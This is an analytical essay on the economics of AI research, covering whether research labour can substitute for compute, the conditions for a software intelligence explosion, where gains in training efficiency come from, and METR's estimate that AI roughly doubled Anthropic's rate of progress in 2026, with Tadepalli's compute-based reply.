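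The study's own checks make the first estimate less certain than its standard error suggests. With data from 2020 onwards, σ for compute was 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be below 1. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ was 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 implies a ceiling on research output, though a distant one at about 325 times today's level. The estimate for near-frontier experiments was low in every check, ranging from −0.77 to 0.13.

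Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the study's findings inconclusive, which seems right. The study is most useful for showing that the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow with frontier models.

### What σ means for a software explosion

Whitfill and Wu wanted to know whether AI systems could cause a software intelligence explosion with a fixed supply of chips. In their model, A is the quality of a developer's algorithms, and

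rate of improvement in A = constant × A^φ × R^λ

The exponent φ measures how past improvements affect the next one. Below 1, each further proportional improvement is harder to find. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work, as before. Suppose AI can replace human researchers completely, so that better algorithms let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips. Progress then explodes under these conditions:

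- σ above 1: φ + λ > 1
- σ equal to 1: φ + (1 − a)λ > 1
- σ below 1: φ > 1

The last condition is very demanding because, when σ is below 1, research output eventually reaches its ceiling. Algorithms would then have to improve faster and faster without any further increase in research effort. If that were possible, a fixed staff of human researchers could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

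The first condition is equivalent to r = λ/(1 − φ) being greater than 1. Economists call r the return to research. Doubling research effort eventually multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses counts of published papers to estimate r in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates, between 1.2 and 1.9, are high enough for an explosion if labour is the only input that matters, though the uncertainty is large.

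Accounting for experiments changes this result a lot. Ho and Whitfill guess from company budgets that compute has a weight of about 0.67. If σ is 1, each estimate is multiplied by the remaining third, which lowers the range to between 0.4 and 0.6. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* similarly argues that models driven by labour alone will overstate the case for an explosion if experiments matter and software progress doesn't greatly reduce the compute they need.

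### Davidson's case for easier substitution

Davidson thinks software progress probably reduces the computing power that experiments need. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many AI researchers and test twice as many models of a given capability. Both inputs then grow together, so it hardly matters whether one can replace the other. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if both inputs grow at the same rate, the condition for an explosion is φ + λ > 1 whatever the value of σ.

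This argument works for models of a fixed capability. It fails if each experiment researchers need uses a fixed fraction of the largest run's compute, because better algorithms don't change how many such experiments the chips can run. A developer could avoid this limit by not making its largest run any bigger and instead using its improved methods to reach the same capability with less and less compute. That would free compute for more experiments, at least for a while.

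Davidson also argues that the economic estimates set too low a ceiling on how much extra labour could speed up software progress. These estimates put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which means that unlimited labour would speed up progress by a factor of between about 2 and 100. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, because abundant labour could shrink experiments, design them better and optimise every part of the system. A washing machine factory has much less to gain from optimisation and has no equivalent of a smaller experiment.

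This is the most important of his arguments, but it rests on intuition, and other people's intuitions differ. Four of the five researchers Forethought interviewed in 2024 guessed that 900 times the labour would speed up AI progress tenfold or less. The formula gives about tenfold when ρ is −0.2, so their guesses suggest a ρ at or below the bottom of Davidson's preferred range. However, they were estimating the effect on all AI progress, and their figures for research alone might have been higher.

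He has a better argument against relying on evidence from factories at all. Economists measure what happens when a firm has more workers of the same kind, but AI researchers could also become cleverer and faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers imagined that everyone at a company became as good as its best employee, and their median guess was that AI progress would go six times faster. Even if that figure is much too high, research probably benefits from ability far more than an assembly line does.

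Long-run estimates of σ tend to be higher than short-run ones, perhaps because firms eventually find new ways to work with the inputs they have. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of years. They could also choose the kind of research that needs the least compute, so progress would stall only if every promising route needed more compute than the developer has.

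His remaining objection applies to his own estimate too. The economic studies cover situations where the ratio of labour to capital changes by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. No one has tested whether the formula holds over such a range, so even a perfect estimate of ρ for present-day research could be a poor guide to an explosion.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Within that range, scarce compute does little to hold back an explosion early on, when AI has increased labour by a factor of ten to a thousand, but it could well stop one later. He estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year without extra hardware.

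### The objection from history

Some critics think that past growth rules out the view that research labour and compute are poor substitutes. In 2012 AlexNet, an image-recognition network, started the modern boom in neural networks. By one estimate, the compute available for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold over the next 13 years, while the human labour devoted to frontier research grew 1,000- to 10,000-fold. Compute per unit of labour therefore rose at least 10,000-fold.

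Researchers were useful in 2012 and developers are desperate for chips now, which is very hard to fit into the formula with ρ at −0.4. Suppose compute and labour matter equally today. In 2012, when there was 10,000 times less compute per researcher, the elasticity of research output with respect to labour would have been only about 0.025, so doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by less than 2 percent. If the two inputs mattered equally in 2012 instead, extra compute would add almost nothing to progress today.

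Whitfill and Wu reply that relative prices also changed enormously. Unless compute and researchers had to be used in fixed proportions, companies would buy much more compute per researcher as chips became cheaper. This explains why the ratio changed, but not why developers still value extra compute so highly, or why compute's share of their budgets hasn't fallen as it got cheaper, which it should have if σ is below 1.

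Davidson accepts that the objection is a strong reason to expect a ρ above −0.2 when the input is simply compute. But he thinks the objection is weaker when the input is near-frontier experiments, because final training runs have grown along with the supply of chips. The number of such experiments has probably fallen a little over the past decade, while research labour, adjusted for duplicated work and less able recruits, has grown perhaps tenfold. If the inputs mattered equally at the start and ρ were −0.4, these changes would have raised the elasticity for experiments from 0.5 to about 0.7. Developers would then want more compute than before but still find extra researchers useful, which fits what they say and buy.

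This reply undermines one of Davidson's own arguments. He had said that near-frontier experiments couldn't be a serious bottleneck, because they had become scarcer over ten years without slowing algorithmic progress. But if they fell by a fifth while effective labour grew tenfold, research output should have roughly doubled by the formula with ρ at −0.4, so steady progress isn't evidence that experiments don't matter.

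A thought experiment also supports the critics' case. In it, a company has all of OpenAI's chips, but its staff think a tenth as fast as OpenAI's and its best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. This company would probably progress much more slowly than OpenAI, perhaps at a tenth of the speed. If so, it would be odd if making OpenAI's researchers ten times faster and much more able brought only a small gain, because the benefits of better labour would have to run out at about the level researchers have already reached.

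A defender of the low ceiling can answer that the slow company would have more chips than its staff could use, whereas OpenAI clearly does not, because its researchers keep asking for more. Davidson doubts that the slow company would have a surplus either, since it could use spare chips to search automatically through many designs. His doubt seems reasonable and makes a sharp limit at today's level of ability harder to defend, but it does not show how high the real limit is.

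### Greenblatt's simpler formula

For smaller changes, the weights can matter as much as σ. In Redwood Research's article on Anthropic's productivity, Greenblatt assumes that σ is about 1 and uses

research progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here means the speed at which the whole staff works. He intends the formula for increases of less than about thirtyfold, because it could be quite wrong for larger ones. He also finds exponents of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, or the reverse, somewhat plausible.

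With his main exponents, a tenfold increase in labour makes research 3.5 times faster. With the alternatives, the figures are 2.0 and 5.0, a slightly wider range than the 2.4 to 4.6 that came from changing ρ from −0.4 to 0.61 with equal weights. A developer that lost half its compute would need its staff to work 1.8 times as fast to make up for the loss under the main exponents, and 1.3 to 5 times as fast under the alternatives.

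Ho and Whitfill's budget figures suggest a labour exponent of about 0.33, near the low end of this range. But budgets reflect the value of a larger staff, while Greenblatt's exponent is for a faster one. The choice of exponent matters for the argument about an explosion, because multiplying Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r by 0.55 gives 0.7 to 1.0, close to the threshold, but multiplying them by 0.33 leaves them far below it.

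### Measurements that could settle it

Companies could improve on Whitfill and Wu's study by publishing how much compute they used for experiments each year, which would replace the assumed ratio of one-third. Data from 2026 would be especially valuable, because AI labour has suddenly become abundant and older data contain no comparable change in labour. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

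An experiment would be better still. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. Suppose some teams get ten times the usual labour, some get ten times the usual compute, some get both and some get neither. With equal weights and no duplicated work, the extra labour would multiply a team's output by these factors:

| σ | With the usual compute | With ten times the compute |
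|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.1 |

So the experimenters wouldn't need to know the exact shape of the formula. If extra labour helped more when compute was plentiful, σ would be below 1, and if it helped less, σ would be above 1. They would still need a fair way to score the teams' results.

Such a trial would be expensive with human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues propose using cheaper AI labour instead, which a company can increase tenfold for one team without hiring anyone. The results might not apply to people, but most of the debate is about AI labour.

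They also suggest surveying research managers, which would be even cheaper. Managers would estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The three answers are enough in principle to work out a, σ and λ, but in practice doubling is too small a change. With equal weights, twice the researchers would raise output by 38 percent if ρ is −0.4 and by 47 percent if σ is 2.58, and few managers could judge so small a difference. Questions about a tenfold change would separate the two cases better, although managers would have less experience to go on.

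A short trial could also make substitution look harder than it is, because teams need time to learn to use extra labour well. And if the teams worked only on small models, the trial would not address the main disagreement, whether small experiments remain useful as final runs grow. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose testing how well improvements found in small runs carry over to larger ones, as well as giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets. Checking this at the frontier would require a training run of frontier size, which only a few companies can afford.

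## Where do gains in training efficiency come from?

Whether small runs predict large ones also matters for explaining past progress. Each year, developers need several times less training compute to reach a given capability. If most of that saving came from new algorithms, more research labour should bring more savings. If it came from better training data, spending on data matters more than its small share of budgets suggests. And if the improvements help mainly in very large runs, part of what people call software progress comes from using more compute, and it would slow down if the supply of chips stopped growing.

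Nobody directly observes how much each input contributes to AI progress. Forecasters usually divide progress into the part explained by growth in compute and "algorithmic progress", which is everything else, including better data.

### How fast software improves

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to more than 200 language models and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given result fell about threefold a year. In 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI compared this figure with later ones. They include estimates by Aaron Scher, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and by Ho himself with other colleagues in 2025, as well as Ho's own best guess, which also covers post-training:

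| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5–64× | both methods |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3× | 2–40× | statistical model |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main fit | 6× | 2–50× | statistical model |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), alternative fit | 20× | 7–40× | statistical model |
| Scher (2025) | 20× | 2–200× | lines on a graph |
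| Ho (2026) | 10× | 2–50× | judgement |

The last two ranges are 80 percent intervals and the others are 95 percent intervals. Over three years, threefold annual progress makes training 27 times more efficient and tenfold annual progress makes it 1,000 times more efficient, so forecasts depend heavily on which estimate is used.

The simpler method, which Ho calls "lines on a graph", is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reach it, and measure how quickly their training compute falls over time. If reaching the level took 10^25 FLOP one year and 2 × 10^24 the next, software progress was fivefold. But only a handful of models are near any given level, so the estimates can be far off. One such line implied progress of 30,000-fold a year. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Comparing only those two models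 would imply fivefold progress in a month, or about 240-million-fold in a year. It is more likely that OpenAI had better software than xAI all along.

Statistical models use all the data at once. In simplified form, they fit

capability = constant + b × (ln(training compute) + g × years)

and software progress is then e^g a year. This only works if the formula is right. It assumes that every laboratory has equally good software at any given time, which Ho calls clearly false.

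An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and software actually improves threefold, but developers with ten times the compute also have software that is twice as good. In the data, ten times the compute then seems to have the effect of twenty times. The fit attributes some of software's effect to compute, and estimates software progress at only 1.7-fold a year. If instead developers with a tenth of the compute have software that is twice as good, perhaps because they train on the leaders' outputs, the estimate is nearly ninefold. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's papers estimated.

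Both methods also lack data, because developers often keep training compute secret and benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Developers may also tune their models to the benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

There are still good reasons to believe that progress is fast. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on the MMLU exam questions, which implies software progress of two- to fivefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Because they measured time rather than operations, some of that gain may come from code that uses chips better. Ho's tenfold estimate is higher than most for pre-training alone, but it is a guess that he says might change from day to day.

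Another reason to doubt tenfold progress a year is that it would have made software about a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Both models are Transformers, and Ho doesn't think they look different enough to explain a gain that large.

### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a modern Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, replaced its newer methods with older ones one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer methods hardly helped. Moving a normalisation step to the start of each layer cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, and a newer activation function cut it by a factor of 1.17. The learning-rate schedules were within 5 percent of one another.

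Gains from separate improvements also didn't multiply. Undoing four of them together raised the compute needed only 1.33-fold, while the individual tests implied a 3.43-fold increase. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that an old component works worse in a modern network than in its original one, so testing improvements one at a time exaggerates their value. They also found that papers introducing a method report larger gains from it than later papers do.

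They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. They trained both on the same web text at a range of sizes and fitted a scaling law to each, where C is training compute:

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2/C^0.093

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067

The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. To match a Transformer trained with C, an LSTM needs more compute by a factor that grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. At 10^15 FLOP the advantage was 7.9-fold, and at 3 × 10^16 it was about 29-fold. (An earlier version of the paper had 6.3 and 26.)

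Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for frontier training compute in 2023. Compared with the methods of 2012, they put the total gain at 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. Because the separate gains multiply, the last column divides up the logarithm of the total:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 72% |
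| Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes tested | 2.6× | 12% |

Two changes that help more as training runs get larger account for 88 percent of the efficiency gain. A developer whose runs stayed at 10^15 FLOP would have gained only 7.9-fold over the same 11 years, or about 21 percent a year. Adding other papers' estimates for mixture-of-experts models, datasets and better ways of splitting text into tokens raises the total to about 76-fold, still far below the gain at the frontier.

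The measured yearly rate of software progress therefore depends on the baseline architecture and on how fast training compute grows. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows 1.7- to 1.9-fold a year, even if nobody has a new idea. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The series shows software progress of about 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but none when compared with ordinary Transformers, because its advantage over them stays at about twofold.

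The gains depended on research as well as compute. Researchers had to invent the Transformer, and without it the extra chips would have trained much worse models. But most of the Transformer's benefit came later, as developers bought more compute, and no amount of further research in 2018 could have produced that benefit sooner.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The evidence comes from very small models. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight chips. The LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the curve has to hold over another five orders of magnitude to reach the frontier of 2023. Extrapolating that far magnifies small errors in the exponents. When the researchers changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent either way, the estimated total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The estimate also differs between versions of the paper.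 The abstract gives 6,930-fold, while Ho's article, which discusses an earlier version, gives more than 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP.

Better settings might also have helped the LSTMs, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Similarly, people long thought that plain gradient descent trained Transformers much worse than the usual method, until later work found settings that nearly closed the gap.

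Other studies disagree about whether the type of network changes the slope. One on speech found that Transformers scale better than LSTMs, as Gundlach and colleagues did, but one on translation found little difference between several designs. The direction of Gundlach and colleagues' result seems believable, since the Transformers' advantage already grew within the range they tested, but their total could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

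### What scale-dependence means if chips run short

Scale-dependent gains complicate the argument about a software intelligence explosion. Estimates of r, the return to research, have mostly assumed threefold software progress a year. Assuming tenfold progress would roughly double these estimates, since ln 10 is about twice ln 3, and make an explosion look more likely. But the estimates also include gains that came from larger training runs rather than research, and correcting for this would lower r. Ho came to think an explosion was less likely, and puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15 percent.

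Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that algorithms might improve much more slowly if training runs couldn't grow. METR did not find a coming bottleneck at Anthropic, and he counts this as evidence against such a slowdown. But Anthropic's compute is still growing, so its experience is little evidence of what would happen if compute were fixed. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, people care about whether algorithms could keep improving quickly with total compute held constant, but the available data can address only narrower questions.

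### The case for better data

Scale can't explain why models improve when training compute doesn't grow. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. That is less than a third of what Grok 3 used in early 2025. Ho thinks better data is the more likely explanation for recent gains of this kind.

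Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that a large fraction of what is called algorithmic progress, though "certainly not all", comes from better data. Developers used to train on messy web pages and now use heavily processed, often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. Millidge grants that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks was a major algorithmic advance, but notes that it also depends on datasets. He considers most other recent changes to networks and training methods minor compared with better data.

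Training a model on another model's outputs can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT learned from BERT, an older language model, and kept 97 percent of its abilities with 3 percent of its training compute. Training both models took 103 percent of BERT's compute, but estimates of software progress usually count only the smaller model's share. Some of the gain that appears to come from better data therefore comes from compute used earlier to train the larger model.

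Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the data argument directly. They trained models using different combinations of published model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved efficiency 12-fold, while switching from GPT-2's design to that of OLMo-2, an open model, improved it 3.7-fold.

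Multiplying those figures would give a 44-fold gain, but Patel and Han report a gain of 1.57-fold per year for both changes together, which is only about 15-fold over six years. The gains evidently overlap when measured in compute, even though the benchmark scores were close to the sum of a data effect and a model effect.

The result also depends on the benchmarks. Models trained on The Pile, a varied collection that includes legal opinions, patents and program code, did worse than those trained on the 2019 text, probably because the tests are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Filtering may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text.

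Small experiments like this one probably undervalue work on the models themselves. Patel and Han think this work mainly made larger runs possible, by keeping training stable across huge numbers of chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a similar case, in which later designs made long context windows possible. With the original Transformer, long texts needed so much memory that utilisation fell to almost nothing. The later designs needed less memory, but this barely shows up as a compute saving on short texts.

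Data can't be the whole explanation. Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs and Transformers on the same text, so data doesn't explain the 7.9-fold efficiency gap between them at 10^15 FLOP. They also cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. Some of the estimates Ho collected are meant to exclude distilled models and synthetic data, and they still show very fast progress.

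Even where better data made training more efficient, spending on data was not necessarily the cause. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han used are selections from the same free web archive. Researchers improved the filtering by training models on different selections and comparing the results, which takes research labour and experimental compute. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han that automated researchers could do this kind of testing, so progress in data might speed up along with the rest of AI research. By contrast, developers have to pay for expert-written examples and training environments.

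### Gains after pre-training

None of these experiments covers post-training, where some of the largest recent gains arose. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pre-training loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured it on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Two weeks later Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic. Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling laws, compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index:

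| Model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on capability, though their losses are almost equal. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scores 10 points higher. At that rate, o3's slightly lower loss would account for less than one point, so nearly all of its lead over GPT-4o must have come after pre-training. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

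Longer trends fit this too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026.

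Pachocki sees pre-training as more fundamental and thinks the many other techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. The two positions are compatible, because reinforcement learning can reward success only if the model already succeeds at the task sometimes. A lower pre-training loss may therefore increase what post-training can achieve, even though the loss doesn't measure that improvement.

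Post-training gains, too, came from more compute as well as better methods. OpenAI said in *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* that it had increased both the training compute for reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning at the time of use by another factor of ten, and that performance improved with more compute, as it had in pre-training. Scores rose 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1, when the method was new, and 6.5 points from o1 to o3. Longer reasoning also makes each answer more expensive, which measures of training efficiency don't count.

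Data spending contributed as well. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article.

Estimates of the gain in efficiency are rough. One puts the gain from early reasoning training at roughly tenfold. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that individual post-training techniques usually improved performance as much as using 5 to 30 times the compute would have. These are one-off gains, and outsiders can't convert them into a yearly rate because developers publish too little about how much compute they put into post-training each year. For the same reason, outsiders can't tell how much of o3's 22-point lead came from better methods and how much from more compute.

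## What caused the faster progress of 2026?

Most of the evidence on what limits AI progress comes from years when people did nearly all AI research. In 2026 developers suddenly had plenty of AI labour, which makes the year a rough test of the competing views. If researchers' time was the limit, AI agents should have sped up progress. If experimental compute was the limit, agents should have helped much less unless researchers also got more chips. Progress could also have sped up without any help from AI if developers trained larger models.

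In spring it wasn't clear that progress had sped up. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own capability index, but was about on trend on Epoch AI's. He thought Anthropic had probably caught up with its rivals or done an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested the model was about five times larger.

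He doubted that AI's help with research was the cause. If it made researchers 1.6 times as productive, as Greenblatt estimated, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a similar figure, 1.15 to 1.2. It explains that the effect shrinks because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of progress.

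### What METR measured

METR had much better data by autumn. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff studied Anthropic from the inside, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

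METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that progress doubled in speed, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. Adding Anthropic's unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made it much less likely that a single lucky model explains the faster progress.

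When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR considers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which could exaggerate its later acceleration, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a worse guide to progress. A third possibility is that the other developers really did speed up less.

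The index also covers only well-specified tasks, and models are close to full marks on many of Anthropic's benchmarks. METR is unsure how well the scores reflect capability in messier work.

Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In a document published in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the document.

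The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

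### Why larger training runs don't explain it

METR, which saw Anthropic's internal compute figures, is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. The public can't check those figures, but rough arithmetic supports METR's conclusion.

Suppose training compute used to grow fourfold a year and software progress was threefold, so effective compute grew twelvefold. If capability scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute, progress 1.9 times as fast requires effective compute to grow 12^1.9-fold, or about 112-fold, a year. If software progress stayed at threefold, training compute would have to grow about 37-fold a year.

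Nothing suggests growth like that. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* covers all of the company's compute, including what it uses to serve customers. Anthropic could have moved most of its experimental compute into final training runs, but the internal figures that METR reviewed would have shown that shift.

So software progress must have sped up. If training compute kept growing fourfold, software progress had to rise from threefold to about 28-fold a year, which is three times as fast on a logarithmic scale. (The estimate of 1.4 for all developers would need only eightfold software progress.)

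METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, though it calls this figure substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". If METR is right, most of the gain came from AI helping people.

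The public can do little to check the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic removed METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, some key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Even the full evidence might not show whether the figure is right, since METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

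### Tadepalli's reply

Ruling out training compute leaves open whether Anthropic's researchers also got more compute for experiments. Tadepalli argues that they probably did, and that this explains much of what METR credits to AI. His argument goes like this:

1. Software progress depends on research labour and R&D compute. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.
2. AI makes researchers K times as productive, which has the same effect as K times the labour.
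3. Each chip-hour is now worth more, because researchers have more ideas to test. If compute has a constant marginal cost, meaning that each extra chip-hour costs the same as the last, the best response is to use K times as much of it.
4. Software progress then becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, 55 percent of the gain comes from AI's help and 45 percent from the extra compute.
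5. Applied to METR's 80 percent, this split gives 44 percent to AI and 36 percent to R&D compute. The remaining 20 percent has other causes.

The argument doesn't depend much on the exact formula. If doubling both inputs doubles research output, a developer facing constant prices will keep the same ratio of compute to effective labour. Its compute will then grow K-fold whether σ is high or low, although how much credit each input gets still depends on the weights.

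Constant marginal cost is the weaker assumption, as Tadepalli accepts. Anthropic has to buy extra compute in a tight market or take it from training and customers. If each doubling of R&D compute multiplies its marginal cost by 2^η, the best response is a smaller expansion, and AI's part of the credit shared by the two inputs becomes

AI's part = (0.55 + η)/(1 + η)

With η at 0, this is Tadepalli's 55 percent. It reaches 80 percent only if the marginal cost rises about 2.4-fold with every doubling, close to the figure of 2.5 that Barlark relays from his post. Applying the formula to METR's estimate, and also varying the exponents, gives these shares of the whole acceleration:

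| Assumption | AI's help | R&D compute |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's main case | 44% | 36% |
| Labour exponent of 0.7 | 56% | 24% |
| Labour exponent of 0.33, as budgets suggest | 26% | 54% |
| Marginal cost doubles with every doubling of compute | 62% | 18% |
| No extra R&D compute | 80% | 0% |

A 2.4-fold rise looks too steep for rented chips, whose market price rose only about 30 percent between January and May. But taking a chip from paying customers could cost Anthropic far more than renting one, because of the lost revenue.

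Once the marginal cost rises, the split of credit between AI and compute depends on how well labour can replace compute. If they are poor substitutes, a developer will pay high prices to avoid running short of compute, so compute keeps more of the credit. According to Barlark, Tadepalli finds that in this case AI's share stays below 75 percent even if the marginal cost quadruples with each doubling. Some of METR's interviews suggest that labour and compute are poor substitutes. One researcher said people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked, and testing that many ideas takes compute as well as code.

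Anthropic might also have been slow to move compute to its researchers. AI would get 80 percent of the shared credit only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, because he thinks frontier companies constantly worry about compute allocation.

### Did Anthropic's researchers get more compute?

Tadepalli's argument shows what a sensible company would do, but not what Anthropic did. R&D compute had been growing quickly for years, and that growth had already contributed to the earlier pace of progress. His account works only if R&D compute began growing faster than before.

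Anthropic's spending is only partly consistent with this. Its compute bill grew about 3.5-fold a year between 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, then rose from $3 billion in that quarter to $10 billion in the third, a rate of about 11-fold a year. But the acceleration in capability began around October 2025, before this surge. Higher prices also account for some of the increase, and much of the compute must have served customers, since revenue was growing rapidly.

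METR's estimate itself gives Tadepalli some support. The table below combines Greenblatt's exponents with the earlier growth rates for training compute and software. It gives the overall speed-up for different gains in researchers' productivity:

| Researchers' productivity | R&D compute stays on its old path | R&D compute expands in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 times | 1.3 | 1.7 |
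| 4 times | 1.5 | 2.3 |

A 1.5- to 2.5-fold gain in researchers' productivity seemed reasonable for mid-2026. Without extra R&D compute, even a 2.5-fold gain produces an overall speed-up below METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and researchers would have to be about 7.5 times as productive to reach 1.9. With extra compute, a 2.5-fold gain is enough to reach the interval. Starting from tenfold software progress, that gain produces a speed-up of 1.4 without extra compute and 1.9 with it.

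This doesn't prove that R&D compute expanded. Greenblatt's exponents are guesses, AI may have helped in ways that code-based estimates miss, and METR's 20 percent for other causes may be too low. But AI labour alone still seems unlikely to account for a doubling.

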